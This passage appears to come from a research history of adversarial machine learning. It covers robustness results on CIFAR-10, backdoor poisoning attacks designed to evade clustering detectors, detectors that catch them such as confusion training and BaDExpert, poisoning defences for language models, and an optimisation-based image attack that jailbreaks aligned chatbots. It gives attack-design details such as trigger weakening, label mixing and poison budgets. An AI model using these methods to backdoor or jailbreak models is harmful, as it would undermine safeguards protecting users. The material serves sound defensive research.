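Croce and colleagues also measured membership inference on the leaderboard's models and found that some robust models leaked no more about their training data than an ordinary model. The leakage depended mostly on the gap between a model's performance on training and test images, which agrees with the group's 2019 explanation.

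### Later records on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind published work similar to Princeton's on training with synthetic images. Sven Gowal and colleagues, from the same team, then used 100 million such images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing, lists their best network at 66.1%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and gained another 4.6 points without outside photographs.

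In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a Vision Transformer, a kind of network that needs a lot of data, on 50 million images from that newer model. They also varied the mix of real and synthetic images while keeping the network and training time fixed. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images only, 73.8% with nine synthetic images to every real one, and 73.6% with synthetic images only. The classifier therefore hardly needed the real photographs, though the generator had been trained on them.

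*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined how robustness grows with the size of the network and of the synthetic data set. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to that study's network, before each activation function, that replaces any feature close to its average value with the average. The theory is that small variations around the average help an attacker more than they help the classifier.

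| Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, 2021 | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), MeanSparse still had the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in July 2026. Its last 1.6 points are less certain than the rest because the step it adds masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They tried an adaptive attack only on a small network, where it reduced the gain from 2.3 to 2.0 points. That attack discourages changes that the step would erase, but it does not replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, the remedy Athalye and colleagues had used.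 Wu and colleagues' network has no such step, so their 75.0% is probably more reliable.

Part of the rise since 2021 comes from larger networks and longer training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for one network of 64.0% with a million synthetic images and 67.3% with 20 million, but the second training run was three times as long.

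They also question the usual explanation that better images make better training data. Synthetic images tend to be easier to classify than real ones, and this may matter more than their quality. In their method, the classifier also learns to match the diffusion model's internal features, which added about 0.7 points to a Vision Transformer trained on 50 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, synthetic images alone raised one network from 49.4% to 54.3%. This gain is much larger than PORT's, but the network had already been trained on a large collection of other images.

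### What synthetic images have not solved

The gap in robustness between training and test images is still large. When Amini and colleagues attacked a leading network trained on synthetic images, it withstood the attack on 93% of CIFAR-10's training images but only 74% of its test images.

More data and larger networks may not close the gap completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The original labels may no longer be right for those images, so a perfect score would be the wrong target.

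Robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.7% accuracy on these images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.9% and 96.1%.

The training also protects largely against only the kind and size of change it used. Wang and colleagues' 70.7% network was 69.8% accurate under L2 attacks of size 0.5, while a network they trained against such attacks reached 84.9%. Without their added step, Amini and colleagues' small network fell from 49% to 12% robust accuracy when the L∞ limit doubled from 8 to 16 brightness levels.

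## Backdoor attacks built to defeat detection by clustering, 2022

Unlike the traffic-sign and patch attacks, backdoor poisoning corrupts the training data. The attacker adds examples that teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two such attacks to evade a popular family of detectors.

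### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

In an early backdoor attack, Tianyu Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limit signs, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) describe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The trained network classified ordinary signs correctly but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. A backdoor attacker can pick a convenient trigger in advance and the network learns to respond to it, whereas an adversarial example has to suit a particular model and often a particular image.

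The attacker doesn't need many images. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, each with a small mark that could be a single pixel. The network then gave the attacker's chosen label to about 90% of test images with the mark. It labelled 92% to 93% of unmarked test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data would, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

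### Why poisoned images cluster

A latent representation is the vector a network computes for an input just before its final decision layer. Researchers had noticed that in a backdoored network, the latent representations of images labelled with the attacker's target class tend to form two clusters, one clean and one poisoned. Qi and colleagues use the term "latent separability assumption" for the belief that this always happens.

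There are two common explanations. Tran and colleagues argue that the trigger alone can predict the target label, so training amplifies its signal until it stands out from everything else in the image. Chen and colleagues point out that the network reaches the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, and classifies a poisoned image as a speed-limit sign because it shows the features of a stop sign plus a sticker.

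The detectors train a network on the suspect data, examine the latent representations for each label, and remove any images that look like a second cluster. The defender then trains a new network on what remains. Qi and colleagues tested four of them:

- Spectral Signature finds the direction in which a class varies most, and removes the images furthest from the average along it.
- Activation Clustering compresses the representations and splits each class in two with k-means, a standard clustering method. A cluster much smaller than its partner is suspect.
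- SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), separates what identifies a class from the variation within it, which it assumes is similar for all classes. It then looks for a class that fits two groups better than one.
- SPECTRE refines Spectral Signature. It makes a robust estimate of how the clean images vary and rescales the space so that this variation is equal in every direction, which makes the poisoned images stand out more.

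Spectral Signature's score for image i is

τᵢ = ( ( rᵢ − r̄ ) · v )²

where rᵢ is the image's latent representation, r̄ the class average and v the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of score separates the two groups almost completely if

‖ μ_clean − μ_poison ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here the μs are the two groups' averages, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With 150 poisoned images in a class of about 5,000, ε is 3% and the averages must be about 14σ apart for the guarantee to hold. An attacker can escape it by using less poison or by bringing the averages closer together. Tran and colleagues thought the second would be difficult, and described spectral signatures as a barrier to designing backdoor attacks.

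### Earlier attempts to hide the poison

Some earlier attacks had defeated detection by clustering, but they required control of the training. An attacker who trains the network can add a term to the loss that penalises any difference between clean and poisoned representations. Te Juin Lester Tan and Reza Shokri, who had worked with the Princeton group on privacy, published an attack of this type in 2020, and several others followed. Such attacks are a realistic threat to someone who downloads a finished model, but not to someone who trains their own model on data from strangers.

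Qi and colleagues assumed the weaker attacker, who can alter only a small part of the training data. The victim then trains a network from scratch, so the attacker must choose the poisoned images before the network that the detector will examine exists.

Earlier papers had already suggested that separation could be weak in this setting. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that do not show the trigger. In most tests, Spectral Signature found none of them, even when given the poisoned class. *Demon in the Variant* includes TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from one class. TaCT reduces the separation, but SCAn could still find the poisoned images.

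### Three changes to the poison

The main change by Qi and colleagues was to give some of the images with the trigger their true labels. They put the trigger on images from all classes and then assigned each a label at random:

label = target class, with probability 1 − η
label = true class, with probability η

The mislabelled images, called payload samples, create the backdoor. The correctly labelled ones, called regularisation samples, weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. For example, one frog with the trigger might be labelled "aeroplane" and another "frog". The network can't fit both labels by relying on the trigger alone, so it also has to use the rest of the image. Its representation of a poisoned image then mixes the trigger with the image's ordinary features, so the trigger sets the image apart less strongly.

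As a side effect, the trigger becomes less reliable. To compensate, Qi and colleagues used a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. The full trigger gives a stronger signal than any the network has learned to ignore, so it can still produce the target label. Xinyun Chen and colleagues had used weakened triggers in 2017 to hide poison from human inspectors.

The third change was to vary the trigger from image to image. Poisoned images with different parts of the trigger have less in common, so they should scatter instead of forming a tight cluster.

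Adap-Blend applies these ideas to an older attack called Blend, which lays a faint picture over the whole image:

x̃ = (1 − α) · x + α · T

where x is the image, T the trigger picture (Hello Kitty in the CIFAR-10 tests) and α its opacity. Qi and colleagues cut the picture into 16 pieces and put a random half of them on each training image, with an opacity of 0.15. At test time they used the whole picture with an opacity of 0.2. With η at one half, they planted 150 mislabelled and 150 correctly labelled images, together 0.6% of CIFAR-10's training set.

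Adap-Patch uses four small patches. Each planted training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and each test image gets two at full opacity. Images with patches normally separate from clean images more clearly than images with blended pictures do, so Qi and colleagues raised η to two thirds, planting 150 mislabelled and 300 correctly labelled images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran six earlier attacks, also with 150 malicious images each: BadNet, Blend, TaCT, ISSBA, Dynamic and CL. BadNet uses a fixed patch, ISSBA and Dynamic create a different trigger for each image, and CL poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. The table gives the share of malicious images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

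| Attack | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| CL | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| TaCT | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

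The SPECTRE column is the strongest evidence, because SPECTRE caught nearly everything else. Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed all of ordinary Blend's poison, so their zeros for Adap-Blend are weak evidence about the new design.

After removing the suspect images, Qi and colleagues retrained the network. Adap-Blend's attack success rate was then 62% to 78%, depending on the detector, compared with 76.5% without a defence. Adap-Patch's was 93% to 98%, compared with 97.5%. SPECTRE had reduced the success rates of all six earlier attacks to below 8%. The new attacks lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 92.0% to about 91.5%.

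Qi and colleagues also measured the separation directly with the silhouette score. For each image this is

( b − a ) / max( a , b )

where a is its average distance to images in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The average is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 for the six earlier attacks, and was 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch.

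The new attacks altered more images than the older ones, and Adap-Patch used different patches. Because these differences could have made the comparison unfair, Qi and colleagues ran two more tests. They repeated the older attacks with 300 altered images, and SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poison. They also used Adap-Patch's triggers without the correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE removed 94.7%.

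The attacks did less well in some other settings. On a VGG-16, an older network design, Spectral Signature removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poison and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's. On the German traffic signs, it removed 43.0% and 74.4%, respectively, but also about a fifth of the clean images. SPECTRE found none of the new attacks' poison in either setting. A separate team reports in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) that Adap-Blend evaded the same four detectors on a VGG-19.

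### Which changes mattered

Qi and colleagues then removed parts of Adap-Blend and tested what was left against SPECTRE.

| Version | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weaker, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Correctly labelled images only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
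| Both (Adap-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The correctly labelled images did the most to hide the poison but removed much of the attack's strength. The weaker, varied triggers restored a good part of that strength and also helped hide the poison.

Adding more correctly labelled images hid the poison better from SPECTRE, which removed 37.1% of it with 100 such images and none with 200 or more. But each addition made the backdoor less reliable, and with 450 the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time even without a defence.

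Using less poison was not enough by itself. When Qi and colleagues cut ordinary Blend to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

### Limits of the two attacks

Both attacks worked best with a moderate amount of poisoned data. At around 1,000 mislabelled images they became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. With only 50, Adap-Blend was well hidden but succeeded 18.1% of the time.

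Some separation between poisoned and clean images also remained. Qi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on images labeled as poisoned or clean to find the best dividing line in latent space. The two groups were much closer than in older attacks, but their distributions still differed. A real defender doesn't have those labels, but the test shows that there was still a difference for a better detector to find. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference completely, as attackers who control training had done.

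The attacks were designed to evade detectors that rely on clustering, but some other defences worked against at least one of them. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. A method that retrains the network with guidance from a cleaned-up copy cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 19.5% and Adap-Blend's to 9.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean inputs to about 81%.

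STRIP screens inputs at test time by overlaying other images on them and flagging those whose predictions stay unusually stable. It caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's test images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Fainter patches at test time reduced detection to 35.0% in one case, but the attack then succeeded only 59.7% of the time.

### Detectors that catch them

Qi and colleagues asked designers of future defences to test against the two attacks, and many have. Mittal's group developed its own defence, confusion training, which changes how the network is trained so that the poisoned samples are detectable.

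*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) groups images by unusual values collected from all of a network's layers instead of only the last one. Hou, Luo and colleagues report catching 92.1% of Adap-Patch's poisoned images and wrongly flagging 1.05% of clean ones. But they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or about 5,000 images, far beyond the level at which Qi and colleagues had found that the attacks stop evading detection.

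Some methods look for the backdoor in the finished model instead. *BAN* (2024) describes a test that adds noise to the model's neurons to expose a backdoor, and reports that it works against Adap-Blend where other methods fail.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) screens inputs at test time. At each layer, it ranks how close an input is to clean examples of the class the network predicts, because an input with a trigger usually starts out far from that class. It gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On CIFAR-10, *TED-LaST* had an F1 score of 93.7% for Adap-Blend and 92.9% for Adap-Patch, while SCAn caught neither attack.

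Detecting poisoned inputs at test time is easier than cleaning a training set, because the trigger appears at full strength. Half of the test inputs were poisoned. Judging from the scores, the method caught about 93% of Adap-Blend inputs and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones. At these rates, if only one input in a thousand had a trigger, more than 98% of the alarms would be false.

The best results for cleaning a training set come from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. Their method needs a few images known to be clean, 30 per class by default:

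1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute a representation of every image from one of its later layers.
2. Rebuild each representation as closely as possible from a weighted average of the clean images with the same label.
3. Subtract the rebuilt version. What remains is whatever the clean images can't explain.
4. Look for a shift that many images in a class share, and select any class where it is unusually large.
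5. In those classes, flag the images that lie furthest in the direction of the shift.

An unusual but harmless photograph may leave a large remainder, but that remainder is unlikely to point in the same direction as hundreds of others. The remainders of poisoned images tend to share a direction because the images share a trigger.

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors. The table gives some of their results for Adap-Blend, as the share of poisoned images caught followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged. AGPD examines the gradients of the network's activations, and PSBD switches off random neurons and measures how predictions change. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

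| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| PSBD | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 9.9% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

FLARE failed here, which supports the suspicion that its earlier test was too easy. Confusion training detected none of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, though it did well on the other two data sets. SCR was the most consistent, but on CIFAR-10 it discarded about 1,800 clean images to remove about 490 poisoned ones. AGPD removed nearly as many poisoned images and discarded far fewer clean ones.

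SPECTRE's 83.4% is much higher than the 6.9% that Qi and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images. They also used more poison, because they concentrated on attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time and the original Adap-Blend does not. On CIFAR-10 they planted about 500 mislabelled images instead of 150, so about 9% of the images with the target label were poisoned, compared with 3% in the original attack. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 clean images, about half of the images with the target label were poisoned. SCR therefore caught a stronger and more conspicuous version of Adap-Blend, and it could do worse against the original attack with 150 images.

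## Finding poisoned samples by confusion training, 2022 to 2023

The detectors that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch evaded all begin by training a network on the suspect data in the usual way. The backdoor forms as the attacker planned, and the defender then looks for traces of it. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this post-hoc detection and object that the traces can be faint when there is little poison, that attackers can suppress them, and that they vary across data sets and networks.

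The Princeton group's alternative, proactive detection, is to design the training so that poisoned samples have to stand out. Once the attacker has handed over the data, only the defender controls it, and can relabel samples, add new ones or change the loss. The resulting network only has to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, so it doesn't need to be accurate.

Qi and colleagues express the difference as two optimisation problems. Let D be the suspect data, A a training method and ξ the rule that flags samples:

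post-hoc: max over ξ of TPR( ξ, A(D) ), with FPR ≤ ε
proactive: max over ξ and A of TPR( ξ, A(D) ), with FPR ≤ ε

TPR is the share of poisoned samples caught, and FPR is the share of clean samples wrongly flagged. By definition, the best proactive detector is at least as good as the best post-hoc one, because a proactive detector can also use ordinary training. This doesn't show how to find a better method, which the group tried to do with confusion training.

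### How confusion training works

The defender needs a small set of images known to contain no trigger. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, this trusted set had 2,000 images. The procedure is then:

1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual, so that it learns both the normal task and any backdoor.
2. Draw one batch from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged, and one from the trusted set.
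3. Give each trusted image a random wrong label. Draw new labels at every step, so that the network can't memorise them.
4. Adjust the weights to lower a combined loss in which the mislabelled batch counts far more. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 6,000 steps.
5. Rank all the suspect samples by their loss and keep those with the lowest. Train a new network on these and start again from step 2, for six rounds in all.
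6. Flag a sample if the final network still predicts the label it has in the data.

The combined loss is

(1/λ) · L( suspect batch ) + ((λ − 1)/λ) · L( mislabelled batch )

With λ = 20, the mislabelled batch has 95% of the weight. If the network can't distinguish trusted frogs from the clean frogs in the suspect data, its loss on frogs is lowest when it gives "frog" a probability of 5% and each of the other nine labels 10.6%, so it does worse on frogs than random guessing would. If a frog has the attacker's trigger and the label "aeroplane", the network keeps the link between trigger and label, because no trusted image contains the trigger and so the mislabelled batch doesn't weaken that link.

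The repeated rounds concentrate the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the five selections keep 25,000, 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and finally 500 of the 50,000 images. If 150 poisoned images survive every selection, their share rises from 0.3% to 30%, and the last network learns the backdoor much more strongly than the normal task.

The network will predict some clean samples' labels correctly by luck. To limit false alarms, the method flags samples only in suspect classes. To identify these classes, it splits each class by whether the network predicts the sample's label, and checks whether two bell curves fit the latent representations much better than one.

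In this invented example, the trigger is a yellow square, the target label is "aeroplane", and only that class looks suspect.

| Training image | Label in the data | Network's prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | frog | lorry | keep |
| Ship | ship | ship | keep |
| Aeroplane | aeroplane | deer | keep |
| Frog with square | aeroplane | aeroplane | remove |
| Horse with square | aeroplane | aeroplane | remove |
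| Another aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | remove |

The ship matches its label by luck but stays, because its class is not suspect. The last aeroplane is a false alarm.

### Results on images and malware

Qi and colleagues tested 14 attacks on four data sets and compared confusion training with 14 other defences, seven of which also detect poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they usually used the least poison that still produced a working backdoor, often 0.3% of the data. Confusion training detected between 94.2% and 100% of the poisoned samples in every case and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones.

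The group's own two attacks were among the hardest to detect. The table gives the share of poisoned images caught, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch, signs | Adap-Blend, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 96.0% / 2.8% | 96.2% / 3.5% | 94.2% / 2.6% | 98.3% / 1.6% |
| SPECTRE | 77.8% / 2.0% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 0% / 3.7% | 0% / 3.5% |
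| Spectral Signature | 1.1% / 4.5% | 51.6% / 4.4% | 64.7% / 25.4% | 43.4% / 17.9% |
| SCAn | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 1.6% | 0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.8% |

SPECTRE did far better on CIFAR-10 here than in the group's earlier study, where it found 6.9% of Adap-Blend's poison. The choice of network probably explains much of the difference, since Adap-Blend's poison separated more clearly in the ResNet-18 used here than in a ResNet-20 with about a fortieth as many weights. That supports the complaint about post-hoc detection, because the attacker's success depended on which network the defender trained.

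After removing the flagged samples, the group retrained a network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch's success rate fell from 100% to 1.4% and Adap-Blend's from 84.8% to 2.2%. No attack in the main tests succeeded more than 4% of the time, whereas at least one attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against each of the 14 other defences. Cleaning an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data set lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.2%.

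On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger, harder data set is more difficult to memorise, so fewer clean samples match their labels by accident. They also used a small network to clean ImageNet, then trained a much larger Vision Transformer on the cleaned data. The Transformer reached about 80% accuracy, and the attacks never succeeded against it.

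The malware data set, Ember, describes 600,000 Windows programs by numerical features. In one of the two attacks on it, the trigger used only features that an attacker could change in a real program file. In both attacks, confusion training caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones.

### A proof for a simple case

Qi and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with two classes and many more input dimensions than training samples. Each input is random noise with a fixed amount μ added to a block of k coordinates, and each class has a separate block. The trigger adds μ to a third block. With only two classes, the wrong label is the opposite one.

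Training makes the classifier's weights a weighted sum of the training samples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). The clean samples in the suspect set and the trusted samples come from the same distribution but have opposite labels, so their contributions roughly cancel. No trusted sample cancels the trigger's contribution. The proof shows that if training stops at the right moment, the detector is very likely to catch almost all the poisoned samples and flag almost no clean ones.

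The result depends on the trigger having its own coordinates, so that destroying the ordinary link can't damage the backdoor. An attacker would want the trigger to share coordinates with the ordinary features. Qi and colleagues present the proof as an explanation of the method and offer no guarantee for deep networks.

### Attacks that make the backdoor depend on normal features

They tried two attacks that might exploit this. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger changes each image's label to the next class in the list, so the network has to recognise the object before it can give the attacker's label. Confusion training caught 86.6% of the poisoned samples, and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after retraining. The other attack, which the group had published earlier, uses a rotation of the image as the trigger instead of adding a foreign pattern. Confusion training caught 83.6% of those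 samples, and the attack succeeded 7.2% of the time after retraining.

Both attacks hid more poison than those in the main tests, but they needed 500 poisoned images instead of the usual 150, and the all-to-all attacker can't make the model give every image one chosen label. The test was limited by the standard that Tramèr and colleagues had set in 2020, because both attacks already existed and nobody had designed one specifically to defeat confusion training.

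*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Grond, a later attack from outside the group that exposed the weakness more clearly. Its trigger is a faint adversarial pattern that imitates the target class's ordinary features. Confusion training erases those features and the backdoor with them. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, confusion training caught 29 and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the clean images. It caught 115 of 1,250 and worked only with 2,500, when it missed one. The attacker has to compute the pattern from a trained classifier, which takes more preparation than choosing a sticker or a picture to blend in.

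Xu and colleagues also got weaker results on Adap-Patch than the Princeton group had. In their tests, confusion training caught 494 of 500 poisoned images, but when there were only 150, it caught 86, or 57%. Qi and colleagues had reported 96.0% with 150. Confusion training also missed Yang and colleagues' stronger version of Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, so the original detection rates for these two attacks seem sensitive to details of the setup.

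### Trusted data and computing cost

The trusted images don't need labels, because the network from step 1 can supply them. The method works less well with fewer images, however. With 250 instead of 2,000, it still caught at least 84% of the poisoned images from each attack on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of the clean ones. Networks retrained on the remaining images were still about 92% accurate. The trusted images in these tests came from the same collection as the training data, and a defender's own photographs might match that data less closely.

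HARVEY, the method in Zhao and Wressnegger's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), doesn't need a trusted set. It begins with the half of the data that a network fits best, which should contain most of the poison. It trains a new network on that half while making it unlearn the other half, then sorts the data again and repeats. The network comes to specialize in the backdoor, so samples it fits easily are suspect. HARVEY cut every attack's success rate to below 2%. But most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data, so the results don't show whether it could find 150 images in 50,000.

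Confusion training takes about twice as much computing as ordinary training. On one graphics card, it took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for Spectral Signature. It also needs a network that is easy to train. It gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Its final test checks whether the prediction equals the label, so it requires a fixed list of labels. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data*, which describes a later detector, lists the need for trusted data and the restriction to classification among the main obstacles to using existing methods.

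### BaDExpert: checking a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to clean. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) adapted deliberate mislabelling to this case. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy gently on a few clean images with wrong labels. The copy loses the ability to do the normal task but keeps the backdoor, which makes it a "backdoor expert". They fine-tune another copy on the same images with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor and preserves the normal task.

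When an input arrives, the original model predicts a label ŷ. The defence then computes

score = ( repaired copy's confidence in ŷ ) / ( backdoor expert's confidence in ŷ )

and rejects the input if the score is low. Suppose the original labels a picture "dog". If the repaired copy gives "dog" 95% and the expert 2%, the score is 47.5 and the picture passes. If the repaired copy gives it 10% and the expert 95%, the score is about 0.1 and the defence rejects the picture. The method makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, unlike defences that try to reconstruct it.

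Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 2,000 clean images. The defense cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.9 percentage points. Its average AUC, the chance that it ranks a backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one, was 99.0%, compared with 83.5% for the best competing detector. On ImageNet, where the defender had about 6,000 clean images, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time against BaDExpert.

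Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch hardly affected the defence, with AUCs of 99.6% and 99.2%. This time the group also designed an attack against its own defence, in which the attacker optimises the test-time trigger so that the backdoor expert does not respond to it. This lowered the AUC to 87.0%, the lowest in the study. Even without a defence, however, the new trigger succeeded only 73.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary patch attack. Xie and colleagues point out that their defence has no certified guarantee.

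Other researchers were working on similar ideas. In 2023, Li, Huang and colleagues published a method that reveals the neurons behind a backdoor by making the backdoored network unlearn clean images. Their 2024 paper, *Expose Before You Defend*, extended the method to text classifiers and tested it on six text attacks.

### Poisoned data for language models

The method for text most similar to confusion training is in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024). It fine-tunes a language model on examples with randomly reset labels, so that the model classifies clean inputs with low confidence. The model still classifies inputs containing a trigger with very high confidence, which lets the defence screen them out. This works for sorting texts into categories, but a chatbot's training examples have no fixed list of labels, and an instruction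 can have many right answers.

Detectors for such data have mostly gone back to looking for signatures. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) compares each response with a reference model's answer, then clusters the suspicious responses by wording. Poisoned responses tend to cluster because they share the attacker's intended output. *GradSentry* (2026) examines how each example would change the model's weights. In its tests, the gradients of poisoned examples were spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean ones.

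Another approach also adds poison to fight poison, but doesn't try to find the attacker's samples. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and give those examples new labels. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and converts the new label back to the original one. For tasks without labels, the model learns to begin its answer with a set prefix when the trigger is present. When LLaMA-3.1 judged whether film reviews were positive, this method cut the success rates of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%, without lowering accuracy. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies defensive poisoning to general instruction data, using 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand.

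*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of text-only filtering on poisoned instruction data, using three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

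## Images that jailbreak language models, 2023

In June 2023, members of the group began to attack finished language models through their inputs. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard attack on image classifiers to chatbots that accept pictures. Qi, Panda and Mittal wrote it with Kaixuan Huang and Mengdi Wang, also at Princeton, and Peter Henderson, then at Stanford. They found that a single altered image could make a model less likely to refuse many kinds of harmful request.

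### How a picture enters a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that describe its content, and a smaller network, which converts those numbers into vectors of the same size as the token vectors. The language model then processes both kinds of vector together. In MiniGPT-4, the open model that Qi and colleagues studied most, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 32 vectors and takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens of text.

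Every step from the pixels to the probability of the next word has a usable gradient, so an attacker with the model's weights can compute how to change each pixel to make a chosen sentence more likely. Text is harder to optimise because a small step away from one token's vector usually doesn't land on another token, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and run the model to see whether each swap helped.

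Pictures also give the attacker far more options. Qi and colleagues count about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures of this size, compared with 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

### One image and 66 sentences

The attack starts from a small set of harmful sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, and looks for an image x that makes the model likely to produce them:

min over x in B of Σᵢ −log p( yᵢ | x )

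B is the set of images the attacker may use. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in image classification, summed over the tokens of each sentence. Qi and colleagues minimized it with PGD, the many-step gradient attack that the group had long used on classifiers. In one version, they started from a photograph of a panda and let each color value change by at most 16, 32 or 64 out of 255. In the other, they started from random noise and set no limit.

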